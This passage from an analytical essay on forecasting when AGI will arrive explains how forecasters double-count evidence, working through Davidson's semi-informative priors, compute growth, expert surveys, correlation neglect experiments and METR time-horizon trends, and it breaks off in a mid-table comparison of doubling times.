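The prior averages over the growth paths the forecaster considered possible, as in the earlier example where rapid growth was 80% likely. The ratio is above 1 for paths on which AGI is more likely than average and below 1 for paths on which it is less likely. It is exactly 1 if the forecaster allowed for only one path and growth followed it. This is why only growth above or below what the forecaster assumed in the prior is new evidence.

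Davidson's 9.5% estimate gives equal weight to spending of $100 million and $100 billion. Someone who learned in 2020 that the higher figure was correct should have raised the estimate to about 12%, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Learning that the lower figure was correct should have reduced it to 6.9%, a ratio of 0.7, even though $100 million is more than 20 times what GPT-3 cost. Fast growth can therefore be evidence against AGI by 2036 if the forecaster had expected it to be faster.

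The rule also applies to calendar years. Even a prior without an explicit growth term reflects some growth, because the fields in its reference classes were growing too. A calendar-year forecaster should therefore adjust only for how much faster AI has grown than a typical field, so only part of the 11% growth in research is a surprise.

Growth may be a symptom of progress as well as a cause of it. Davidson notes that the rising number of AI researchers is evidence that earlier research went well, and that none of his trial definitions reflects this. He also thinks a $100 billion training run is plausible only if earlier investments have paid off. A forecaster who accepts this can reasonably put the chance of AGI on the high-spending path above 12%. But the adjustment belongs only in the estimate for that path. It also overlaps with any later update on AI systems' recent achievements, since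 those achievements attracted the money.

### Assumed and actual spending

The conservative forecast is already obsolete, because the largest training run passed $100 million at least ten years before the forecast date of 2036. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Davidson's final central estimate assumes $1 billion by 2036, but Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* projected in 2024 that the largest runs would exceed that amount by 2027.

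Compute has grown just as far. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations. The conservative forecast assumed a hundredfold fall in price and spending of $100 million, which would put the largest run in 2036 at about 6.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *New York Times* figures of nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the *Times* figures, compute grew more in about six years than the conservative forecast had allowed for in sixteen.

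The aggressive forecast implies about 6.5 × 10²⁹ operations, still about 650 times more than GPT-6 Astra. The table compares the average yearly growth each forecast requires with recent rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Yearly growth | Conservative forecast, 2020 to 2036 | Aggressive forecast, 2020 to 2036 | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.5-fold |
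| Computing performance per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold (since 2023) |
| Compute in the largest training run | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold (since 2020) |

If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the largest run would pass $100 billion in about 2031. Recent growth is therefore faster than the average rate in even the aggressive forecast, which reaches $100 billion by 2036. That alone doesn't contradict the forecast, because it specifies only the endpoint, and rapid growth followed by a long slowdown could lead to the same amount.

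Comparisons of this kind go wrong when they mix one training run with a company's whole budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a hundred times Davidson's conservative figure. But that money also pays for serving customers and for research. Denain and Wu explain that developing even one model includes running experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released, all before the final run. Davidson would ideally have counted the total compute used in AI research, but chose the largest system because it was easier to measure and forecast. Anyone who uses company budgets has to rebuild the prior on company budgets too, because otherwise the apparent surprise will partly reflect the change of measure.

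A reader in late 2026 who still holds the equally weighted 9.5% can justifiably drop the conservative forecast and move to the aggressive forecast's 12%. It would be a mistake to then raise the 12% because compute has grown more than 3,000-fold since GPT-3. The aggressive forecast already includes growth on that scale, since it has spending rise from $4.6 million to $100 billion. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 to account for that growth again would give about 25%.

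Within Davidson's model, the growth since 2020 actually lowers the forecast if it has not produced AGI. The rise from GPT-3 to 10²⁷ operations amounts to about 38 of the 69 future trials on the aggressive path. Those 38 are now failures, and 31 trials remain:

31/(299 + 193 + 38 + 31) = 5.5%

Each further tenfold rise in compute by 2036, beyond the aggressive forecast, would add a little under two percentage points. Like the 4.2%, this is not a current estimate, but it follows from the same trial definition that produced the 12%. A forecaster who counts the extra trials from compute growth also has to count the extra failures.

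## Past failure counted once or twice

People often argue that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon because researchers have been trying to build it since the 1950s. This justifies lowering an estimate that ignores those decades. But Davidson's 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 already accounts for 64 years of failure. A forecaster who starts there and updates on the same years again treats the record as 128 years long, which lowers the forecast too far, to 16/(299 + 128 + 16), or 3.6%.

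The size of the error depends on how optimistic the forecaster was at the start. These figures use calendar years and one virtual success:

| First-trial probability | AGI within 16 years, ignoring all failures | With 64 failures counted once | With 64 failures counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 11% |
| 1/10 | 64% | 18% | 10% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
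| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns little from 64 failures, so counting them again does little harm. But people who adjust an estimate by intuition can easily lower it more than the formula would. Halving 4.2% to 2.1% because of the track record would be too much even if the 4.2% didn't already include it, since at 1/300 all 64 failures lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. Davidson concludes that past failure cannot justify a very low probability of AGI by 2036. An estimate well under 5% has to come mainly from a belief that, before anyone started, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

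This matters when people use Davidson's forecast to check others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the framework mainly as an outside check on models built from the details of AI research, and puts less value on its specific outputs. A forecaster who averages such a model with Davidson's estimate has already given some weight to the past failures, and should not then lower the average by their full effect.

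Failures after 2020 are new evidence, but the forecast falls mostly because less time is left. If 2026 ends without AGI, the 4.2% becomes 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, while the chance for the following year is 1/370, only slightly below the 1/364 for 2021. In 2021 Davidson suggested that readers who thought the state of AI ruled out AGI for five years could count the failures up to 2025 in advance. Doing so cut his overall estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%. A reader who followed this suggestion had no reason to lower the estimate again when 2025 ended without AGI.

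### Weights on several rules

The 4.2% comes from a single rule, meaning one choice of first-trial probability, start date, trial definition and number of virtual successes. Davidson's overall estimate averages several rules, with weights he calls a hyperprior. The failures then affect the forecast twice, by lowering the estimate within each rule and by shifting weight towards the rules under which failure was likely.

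Suppose two rules start with equal weight, and one gave a 50% chance of no AGI by 2020 while the other gave 25%. Since AGI did not arrive by 2020, the weights should now be 2 to 1, or 67% and 33%.

Davidson says the initial weights should ignore the failure to develop AGI by 2020, so that it isn't counted twice. A forecaster should not give a rule a small initial weight just because it made early AGI likely. Someone might reason that the more optimistic rule can't be right because otherwise AGI would be here by now, and so set the initial weights at 67% and 33%. Updating those weights on the failures gives 80% and 20%, which counts the failures twice.

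It is also a mistake never to update the weights. Davidson at first thought updating them was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind after working through an example with a red button. Under one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes one. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes it, so he thinks there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound. But he also gives each press a 25% chance of making one, so he puts the chance of three silent presses at 0.75³, or 42%. These estimates are inconsistent, because the button can't be more likely to stay silent forever than to stay silent for three presses. If Alex updated his weights after each silent press, he would put the chance of three silent presses at 56%.

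### The same failures used zero, one and two times

Davidson works through a case with equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. To update the weights, one needs the chance that each rule gave to 64 failures in a row. For 1/10 it is:

9/10 × 10/11 × … × 72/73 = 9/73

The other two are 99/163 and 999/1063. The first update multiplies each initial weight by the matching fraction, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. The second update does the same to the new weights, using the same fractions.

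| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures | AGI by 2036 | Initial weight | Weight after one update | Weight after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9/73 = 12% | 16/89 = 18% | 33% | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| 1/100 | 99/163 = 61% | 16/179 = 8.9% | 33% | 36% | 29% |
| 1/1000 | 999/1063 = 94% | 16/1079 = 1.5% | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| **Average forecast** | | | **9.5%** | **5.4%** | **3.9%** |

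The first two averages are Davidson's, and the 3.9% follows from the same fractions.

Counting imaginary histories confirms the 5.4% figure. Suppose 3,000 histories start in 1956, with 1,000 following each rule. By the end of 2020, AGI has not arrived in about 123, 607 and 940 of them, a total of 1,670. By 2036, it has still not arrived in 101, 553 and 926, a total of 1,580. So AGI arrives by 2036 in 90 of the 1,670 histories that, like ours, had no AGI by the end of 2020, which is 5.4%.

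It is legitimate to use the failures both to update within each rule and to compare the rules, just as the climate scientists legitimately used one temperature record twice. Leaving out the comparison between rules gives 9.5%, and making it twice gives 3.9%. Someone who also counted 128 failures within each rule would get 3.5%.

The fixed weights behind the 9.5% also have Alex's problem. Averaging the three 16-year forecasts gives 9.5%, but averaging the rules' chances for each year and then combining the years gives 9.7%. With updated weights, both methods give 5.4%.

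Updating the weights changes the forecast less when the rules are closer together or more pessimistic. With equal starting weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the forecast is 5.2% if the weights stay fixed, 4.4% after one update and 3.7% after two. With 1/1000 and 1/10,000, updating only lowers it from 0.82% to 0.80%. The correct update can also raise a forecast. Davidson pairs the calendar-year rule with one that starts counting only when an AI system first uses 10²¹ operations. Because this rule starts late, it counts few failures, so its weight rises from 50% to 55% and the combined forecast rises from 13% to 14%.

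A hyperprior can also make a forecaster learn more from failure than they intended. With half a virtual success, 100 failures lower a first-trial probability of 1/300 to 1/500. If the forecaster instead splits the weight equally between first-trial probabilities of 1/200 and 1/600, which also average 1/300, the same failures lower the average to 1/550. The virtual successes and the hyperprior both express uncertainty about how hard AGI is. Davidson finds that using 0.65 virtual successes instead of 0.5 restores the original update.

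### An earlier start date or a lower first-trial probability

Some people would start the count of failures long before 1956, because humans have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but it assumes that AGI was as likely in a Bronze Age year as in 2020. Davidson instead scales earlier years by the pace of technological progress, which he measures by growth in French income per head. On this measure, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 contains only 139 trials.

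A forecaster who gave the first of those trials a 1/100 chance of success would have reached 1/(100 + 139), or 1/239, by 1956. They could equally well start in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239, because the two descriptions lead to identical forecasts:

16/(99 + 139 + 64 + 16) = 16/(238 + 64 + 16) = 5.0%

(Davidson's general formula for this exchange, in a footnote, multiplies the early failures by the number of virtual successes. It should divide by that number, as his main formula does. With one virtual success the answer is the same.)

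A forecaster counts the early failures twice by lowering the first-trial probability to 1/239 because of the long history before 1956 and also starting the count in 5000 BC. The resulting probability is 16/(238 + 139 + 64 + 16), or 3.5%.

Whether an early start date counts past failure twice therefore depends on why the first-trial probability is low. Davidson's reviewers suggested a reference class of very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Someone who chose 1/239 because those projects failed could still use an early start date for AI, since the failures of alchemists are different evidence from the failures of people trying to automate thought.

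### Many breakthroughs, priced in once

Another common argument for a low forecast is that AGI needs many separate breakthroughs. Davidson's conjunctive model treats AGI as several independent achievements, all of which researchers must complete. Each achievement has its own first-trial probability, and the chance that all are complete by some date is the product of the separate chances.

Take two achievements with a first-trial probability of 1/100 each. Each has a 100/199 chance of completion within a century, so the chance of both is about 25%, the same as for a single project at 1/300. The forecast for 2036 then takes three steps:

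Both complete by 2020: (64/163)² = 15.4%

Both complete by 2036: (80/179)² = 20.0%

AGI by 2036, given no AGI by 2020: (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4) = 5.4%

This is higher than the 4.2% for a single project. Needing two achievements makes success in the first few decades less likely, so more of the same 25% chance falls in later decades. Davidson's figure is 6.9% with 100 achievements and the same chance of success within a century. He gets similar results from a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order.

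The comparison holds the 25% fixed because Davidson had already allowed for multiple breakthroughs when he chose 1/300. He thinks the past technologies in his reference classes probably needed several breakthroughs too. He also thinks AGI needs unusually many, which is one of his reasons for choosing such a low number. A forecaster who overlooks this might keep 1/300 and apply it to each of the two achievements. The chance of achieving both is then 3.1% by 2020 and 4.5% by 2036, so the forecast falls to 1.4%. That is about a quarter of the 5.4%, and the whole difference comes from allowing for the same difficulty twice. Readers whose first-trial probability did not allow for multiple breakthroughs should lower it once.

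None of these figures rests on an assumption about how many achievements were still missing in 2020. Someone who knows that particular achievements were missing has further evidence, of a kind Davidson deliberately leaves out. If each missing achievement follows Laplace's rule, with 64 failures since 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one missing, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Lowering this estimate again because AGI does not exist would count the same evidence twice, since the absence of AGI follows from the missing achievements.

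The steep fall also depends on the achievements being independent. In this model, solving 997 of 1,000 problems would give no reason to expect the last three to be easy. If one obstacle blocks all three, multiplying their probabilities counts it three times.

### Judging a prior by the size of its update

One of Davidson's arguments comes close to using the failures twice. He gives a 20% initial weight to AGI being impossible and then updates on the 64 failures. The weight rises to 23% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, 29% if it is 1/100, 52% if it is 1/20 and 67% if it is 1/10. He finds the largest increases implausible, and he treats the increases as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and weak evidence against any above 1/100.

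Rejecting a first-trial probability of 1/10 because it leads to a large update arguably uses the same evidence twice. The update is large only because 1/10 made the 64 failures unlikely, so rejecting it for that reason looks much like rejecting it because AGI hasn't arrived, which Davidson tells forecasters not to do when setting initial weights. The forecaster would then update the remaining values on the same failures. In the example with three first-trial probabilities, dropping 1/10 before the update gives 4.4% instead of the correct 5.4%.

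In its defence, the argument needs only an imagined record of failure. Someone in 1956 could have asked how confident they would be that AGI was impossible if 64 years of research failed to produce it. A 20% initial chance of impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/10 imply an answer of 67%. If that seemed far too high, those assumptions did not express what they believed, and they could have noticed this before any research had failed. Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes in a similar way, by asking how far 50 or 100 failures ought to lower an estimate.

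The defence is persuasive, but an implausible update shows only that something in the set-up is wrong, and the problem may not be the first-trial probability. The 67% is partly due to the forecaster considering only two possibilities, that AGI is fairly easy or that it is impossible. If they divide the other 80% equally among first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to only 31%, so they can avoid the implausible update without rejecting 1/10 in advance.

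Whether a forecaster has reused the evidence depends on whether they would have made the same objection if AGI had arrived in 1990, which is hard to know after seeing the record. Davidson's text therefore shows a possible overlap but does not establish a double count. The overlap probably has little effect on his central estimate of 1/300, because that estimate rests mainly on the reference classes and he mentions the large updates only in a footnote when explaining his preferred range.

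## Expert optimism in the prior and again in the update

Expert opinion can also influence a forecast before the forecaster mentions it, and in AI forecasts it often raises the probability. Davidson leaves out AI researchers' views on when AGI will arrive, but he accepts their belief that it is feasible in principle, citing Katja Grace's 2017 survey of AI experts.

That belief matters most in his top-rated reference class, ambitious but feasible technology. He justifies including AGI in the class by noting that experts regard it as feasible and that several well-funded, prestigious organisations are trying to develop it. Someone who starts from this class and then raises the forecast because serious people think AGI is possible, or because large companies are betting on it, is reusing the reasons for choosing the class.

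### How much feasibility can add

Experts' belief that AGI is feasible may also lower the weight a forecaster gives to AGI being impossible. Davidson's initial weight is 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his low one. He says he set these weights by intuition, so we can't tell from his text how much expert opinion lowered them.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that, without experts, a forecaster would think it 50% likely that AGI is impossible. Suppose also that experts are nine times as likely to call AGI feasible if it is possible as if it isn't. Their judgement lowers the chance of impossibility to 10%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failures, the forecast is then:

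Chance that AGI is possible: (0.9 × 299/363)/(0.9 × 299/363 + 0.1) = 88%

AGI by 2036: 88% × 16/379 = 3.7%

Without the experts' judgement, the forecast would have been 1.9%. Counting their judgement twice lowers the initial chance of impossibility to about 1%, but raises the forecast only to just under 4.2%. The forecast can't exceed 4.2%, because that is the forecast of someone who is certain that AGI is possible.

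The mistake has a larger effect if the forecaster adjusts the final figure directly. The rise from 1.9% to 3.7% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2 for AGI by 2036. Applying that ratio again gives 7.1%, which even certainty that AGI is feasible could not justify.

Doubts about feasibility can be counted twice too. Davidson's 1/300 includes a correction for fields that failed. If some of those fields failed because their aims were impossible, as in alchemy, the 1/300 already includes some risk of impossibility, and applying the separate 10% counts that risk again. Davidson doesn't say which failures he had in mind, so this is only a possible overlap. It would account for at most the difference between 4.2% and 3.7%.

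The experts in the 2017 survey knew of six decades of AI research, so their confidence that AGI is feasible may also partly reflect achievements that Davidson otherwise excludes. This overlap with progress in AI is probably small, because the idea that AGI is feasible is as old as the field. The proposal for the Dartmouth conference already included the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. But people who doubt that conjecture are less likely to become AI researchers, so agreement among researchers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among outsiders.

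### What the experts' dates add

The survey that Davidson cites as evidence that AGI is feasible also asked experts when AI would exceed human performance. A reader who adopts Davidson's prior and then updates on those dates therefore uses the survey twice. This is legitimate if the reader counts only what the dates add to the judgment that AGI is feasible, because an expert who expects AGI in a particular decade must also think it possible.

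Suppose that in 1,000 imaginary histories AGI arrives soon in 100, later in 400 and never in 500, and that experts respond as follows:

| | AGI soon | AGI later | No AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All histories | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Experts consider AGI feasible | 90 | 360 | 50 |
| Experts consider it feasible and give an early date | 60 | 120 | 25 |

The chance of AGI soon is 10% before considering the experts' views. Their belief that AGI is feasible raises it to 90/500, or 18%, and their early date then raises it to 60/205, or 29%. The early date has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 for AGI soon by itself, but only 1.9 once their belief in feasibility is known. A forecaster who started from 18% and used 3.7 would reach 45% instead of 29%.

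The experts' dates may also overlap with other parts of a prior. Researchers know that compute has grown and that earlier attempts at AGI failed, and they presumably allow for both. Davidson's compute version already includes those facts, so the experts' dates add less to it than to a prior that ignores compute.

The dates vary widely with the question and with who is asked. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay that argues for short timelines, cites a survey in which the median expert date was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The estimates on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold at the time were 2033 and 2032. But a survey question about AI automating all human jobs produced a median of 2116, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 2081 for AGI. All of these figures predate the advances of 2026. Automating every job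 is also harder than reaching Davidson's AGI, because it includes physical work and requires people to adopt the technology.

### Forecasters who have seen the same facts

A reader can also count the same evidence twice by updating on an event and then on an expert's reaction to it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes changing his mind about superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030.

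Patel calls the speed of AI's progress in mathematics a really important update. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, which carries a million-dollar reward. A reader who has already raised their forecast because of these results should not count them again after reading the essay.

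The essay contains other evidence that may be new to that reader. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

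Patel also argues that the results in mathematics matter more for AI research than for mathematics itself. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of solved problems is of limited use to them. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and systems that are very persistent in combining known ideas can find these. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher he knows thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel and Ord disagree about what the same results imply, and neither adds a new result.

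An argument like Patel's can still justify a change in someone's forecast if they knew about the mathematics but had never considered what it implied for AI research. If they had already drawn the same conclusion, the argument gives them no reason to change their forecast again.

Patel's conversion might seem to be evidence in its own right, because he had been a prominent sceptic. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning capabilities and that this made them less productive. To see how strong that evidence is, suppose that progress in mathematics like that of 2026 was 60% likely if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and 20% likely if it doesn't. Suppose also that after such progress, a sceptic changes their mind 80% of the time if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and 70% of the time if it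 doesn't, and that without such progress, they do so 5% of the time either way.

If someone hears about the conversion but not the mathematics, its likelihood ratio is:

(0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5%)/(0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%) = 50%/18% = 2.8

For someone who already knows about the mathematics, a sceptic's conversion multiplies the odds by only 80/70, or 1.14. If the probability of superintelligence by 2030 starts at 20%, the mathematics raises it to 43% and the conversion raises it to 46%. Using the full factor of 2.8 for the conversion would give 68%. With three converted sceptics, the correct figure is 53%, even if they interpret the mathematics independently of one another. Using 2.8 for each of them would give 94%.

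The ratio of 1.14 allows that a well-informed sceptic may have noticed something the reader missed. Patel has unusual access to researchers, but he also shares what he hears from them. In the interview *Noam Brown* (2026), two months before the essay, he and Brown discussed what progress in mathematics implies about automating AI research, so a regular listener may already have heard part of the argument.

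The same opinion can also reach a reader by several routes. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks that, if nothing slows AI down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. He gave his warning in three lectures and on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel summarised the estimate, and Mowshowitz (2026) quoted that summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Someone who sees the estimate in all of these places has still heard only one person's opinion.

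People with access to the same facts can still disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both follow AI closely, so much of the gap probably comes from how they interpret the evidence. An expert's view can therefore be useful even to a reader who knows everything the expert knows. But a reader who hears only from forecasters on Kokotajlo's side will think the evidence is clearer than it is.

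### An experiment on overlapping sources

Psychologists and economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for overlapping sources. Enke and Zimmermann ran the main experiment on it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Their subjects, mostly students in Bonn, estimated a hidden number and earned more for accurate answers. The only clues came from four computers, A to D, which each produced an unbiased but imprecise estimate.

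All subjects saw computer A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries. In the control group, each intermediary passed on the estimate of computer B, C or D unchanged. In the other group, each intermediary reported the average of that estimate and computer A's, like newspapers that add their own reporting to the same agency story. The subjects had a diagram of the arrangement and had to pass a test on how it worked.

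In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw these four numbers, while the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, the last three having each been averaged with computer A's 12. The second group could recover the originals, since doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the best estimate was the average of the original numbers, 7.75. Averaging the second group's numbers gives 9.88, because computer A then counts for 62.5% of the answer instead of 25%. The median answer was 7.95 in the control group and 9.2 in the second group, according to Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper, which covers the first 140 subjects.

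The later version had 188 subjects in its main groups, of whom 94 saw overlapping reports. In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann score each subject from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). With overlapping reports, the median score was 0.68 when subjects could earn up to 10 euros and 0.65 when they could earn up to 30, so higher stakes made almost no difference. In the control groups, the medians were 0.05 and 0.02.

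A statistical model that sorts the 94 subjects into two types puts 83% in a group with a typical score of 0.79 and 17% in a group that came close to the right answer. The 83% is the model's estimate of how common the error was, not a count of subjects who made it. Most people in the larger group made some allowance for the overlap, but far too little.

Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain the error. When Enke and Zimmermann told another 46 subjects to think carefully about what the intermediaries were doing, the median score fell to 0.09. In a different test, the intermediaries multiplied the estimates by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for it. People seem to notice a distortion within one source more easily than an overlap between several. A reader may likewise discount an AI company's boast about its own product but miss that five commentators all rely on that boast.

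Trading didn't remove the error. Another 288 subjects bought and sold assets whose value was the hidden number, and learned the true value after each round. In the markets with overlapping reports, prices were too high when computer A's estimate was relatively high and too low when it was relatively low. Enke and Zimmermann also found correlation neglect when they gave subjects two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth.

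The bias doesn't appear in every setting. In a simpler version of Enke and Zimmermann's task, the median subject made no error. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) reports an experiment in which people valued a lottery after seeing its results and those of another lottery. The experiment found no sign of the kind of correlation neglect it tested for, although Bayesian reasoning could not explain the valuations when the two lotteries were negatively correlated. Professional forecasters may also do better than students, although they have no diagram showing who influenced whom.

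### What partly dependent opinions are worth

Ignoring every overlapping opinion can be worse than overcounting them. In the experiment, someone who recovers the originals has four independent estimates to average. Someone who averages the reports as they stand gives weights of 0.625 to computer A and 0.125 to each of the others. If the computers are equally accurate, the variance of this average, relative to that of a single estimate, is:

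0.625² + 3 × 0.125² = 0.4375

That is as accurate as averaging 1/0.4375, or about 2.3, independent estimates. Someone who dismisses the intermediaries because they all repeat computer A has only one estimate. Neglecting the overlap is therefore the smaller mistake here, although someone who makes it will think their answer is as reliable as the average of four independent estimates.

If n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, two forecasts are worth 1.3 independent ones, six are worth 1.7, and even a very large number are worth no more than two. It is therefore well worth getting a second opinion from the same circle of experts, though a sixth would add very little.

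### Combined forecasts with shared inputs

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, published a summary of the evidence on when AI might become powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future (transformative AI). He put the chance of this at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Six of the nine pieces in his main table concerned analyses from Open Philanthropy. He disclosed this connection but did not say how much weight he gave each piece, so readers can't tell how far he allowed for overlap.

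Three of the nine gave probabilities by date. For 2036, they were about 20% from AI experts, 18% from Cotra's report, and 8% from Davidson. The average is 15%, which fits Karnofsky's "more than 10%". An average can't fall outside the range of the forecasts, but a reader who starts from 5% and treats the three as independent reasons to update would multiply the odds by 4.75, 4.2 and 1.7 in turn and reach 63%, more than three times the highest forecast.

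Even a simple average can give a shared assumption too much weight. In this average, Cotra's report has a third of the weight. Davidson's has another third, and 30% of its initial weight is on compute trials that use Cotra's price data. Cotra's assumptions therefore affect about 43% of the average.

The people behind these forecasts also influenced one another. Davidson thanks Cotra, Karnofsky and Grace for their comments on his report. He chose the year 2036 based on Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, which gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. In 2021 Karnofsky again put the chance by 2036 at more than 10%, citing reports that came largely from his own colleagues. This influence doesn't make any of the forecasts wrong, and comments from knowledgeable people probably improved them, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

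However, coming from the same organisation is only a rough sign of overlap, so one has to compare the inputs to find it. Some of Karnofsky's nine pieces dealt with different questions, and two colleagues can disagree about everything that matters to a forecast, but researchers who have never met may rely on the same price data.

Epoch AI's 2023 review of timeline models also gave weights to models that share inputs. Weights can correct for the shared inputs if they reflect both how good each model is and how much it adds to the others. Suppose all nine of Karnofsky's pieces had been equally accurate forecasts of the same thing, the errors of the six from Open Philanthropy had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and the errors of the other three were independent. The six would then be worth 1.7 independent forecasts, and all nine would be worth 4.7. The most accurate average would give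 the six a combined weight of 36%, whereas equal weights would give them 67%.

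## Recent progress inside an extrapolated trend

Since 2025, many AI forecasts have started from a trend line instead of a base rate or a survey. The forecaster fits a line to past measurements of AI systems and extends it until it reaches some level of ability. This line is also a historical prior, because it gives the pace the forecaster expects before considering anything new. Its slope already reflects everything that drove progress in the fitted years, including growth in compute and the number of researchers, and the help those researchers got from AI.

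Compute affects the slope through its growth rate, while AI assistance affects it through its level. As in Davidson's forecasts, compute changes the result only if it grows faster or more slowly than expected. If AI made research 10% faster throughout the record, the slope already includes that 10%, and progress will exceed the trend only if AI speeds research up by more than that.

### METR's time horizons

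The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes how it times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve of success rate against task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate.

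GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures task difficulty by how long people take, not by how long the system works. GPT-5's chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third and always fails at another third.

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it switched to a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months (METR, 2026).

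Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers METR's November 2026 update, also gives a doubling time of about four months. METR found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. It added much longer tasks in the update because it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the old ones. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

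### Three departures from the seven-month trend

*AI 2027* is a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the modelling behind the scenario's dates in *Timelines Forecast*. They forecast when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

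One of their two models extends METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months of working time, or about 250 hours, which is almost exactly ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's was ten years, which is just over 16 doublings.

The model departs from the seven-month trend in three ways. It starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the 7 months for 2019 to 2025, the 3.5 months METR found from 2024 onwards, and an even faster trend on another coding test. It also gives a weight of 45% (Lifland) or 40% (Jurkovic) to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Finally, it assumes that AI systems will increasingly speed up research on algorithms. In Jurkovic's version, this research goes 1.1 times as fast at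 the start and 5.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The model attributes half of progress to algorithms and half to compute, so overall progress at that point is (5.5 + 1)/2 = 3.25 times as fast.

With a constant doubling time, ten doublings take ten times as long as one. On the accelerating curve, the times form a shrinking series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … + 1.74 = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1 = 29.3 months

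| Assumptions | Time for ten doublings |
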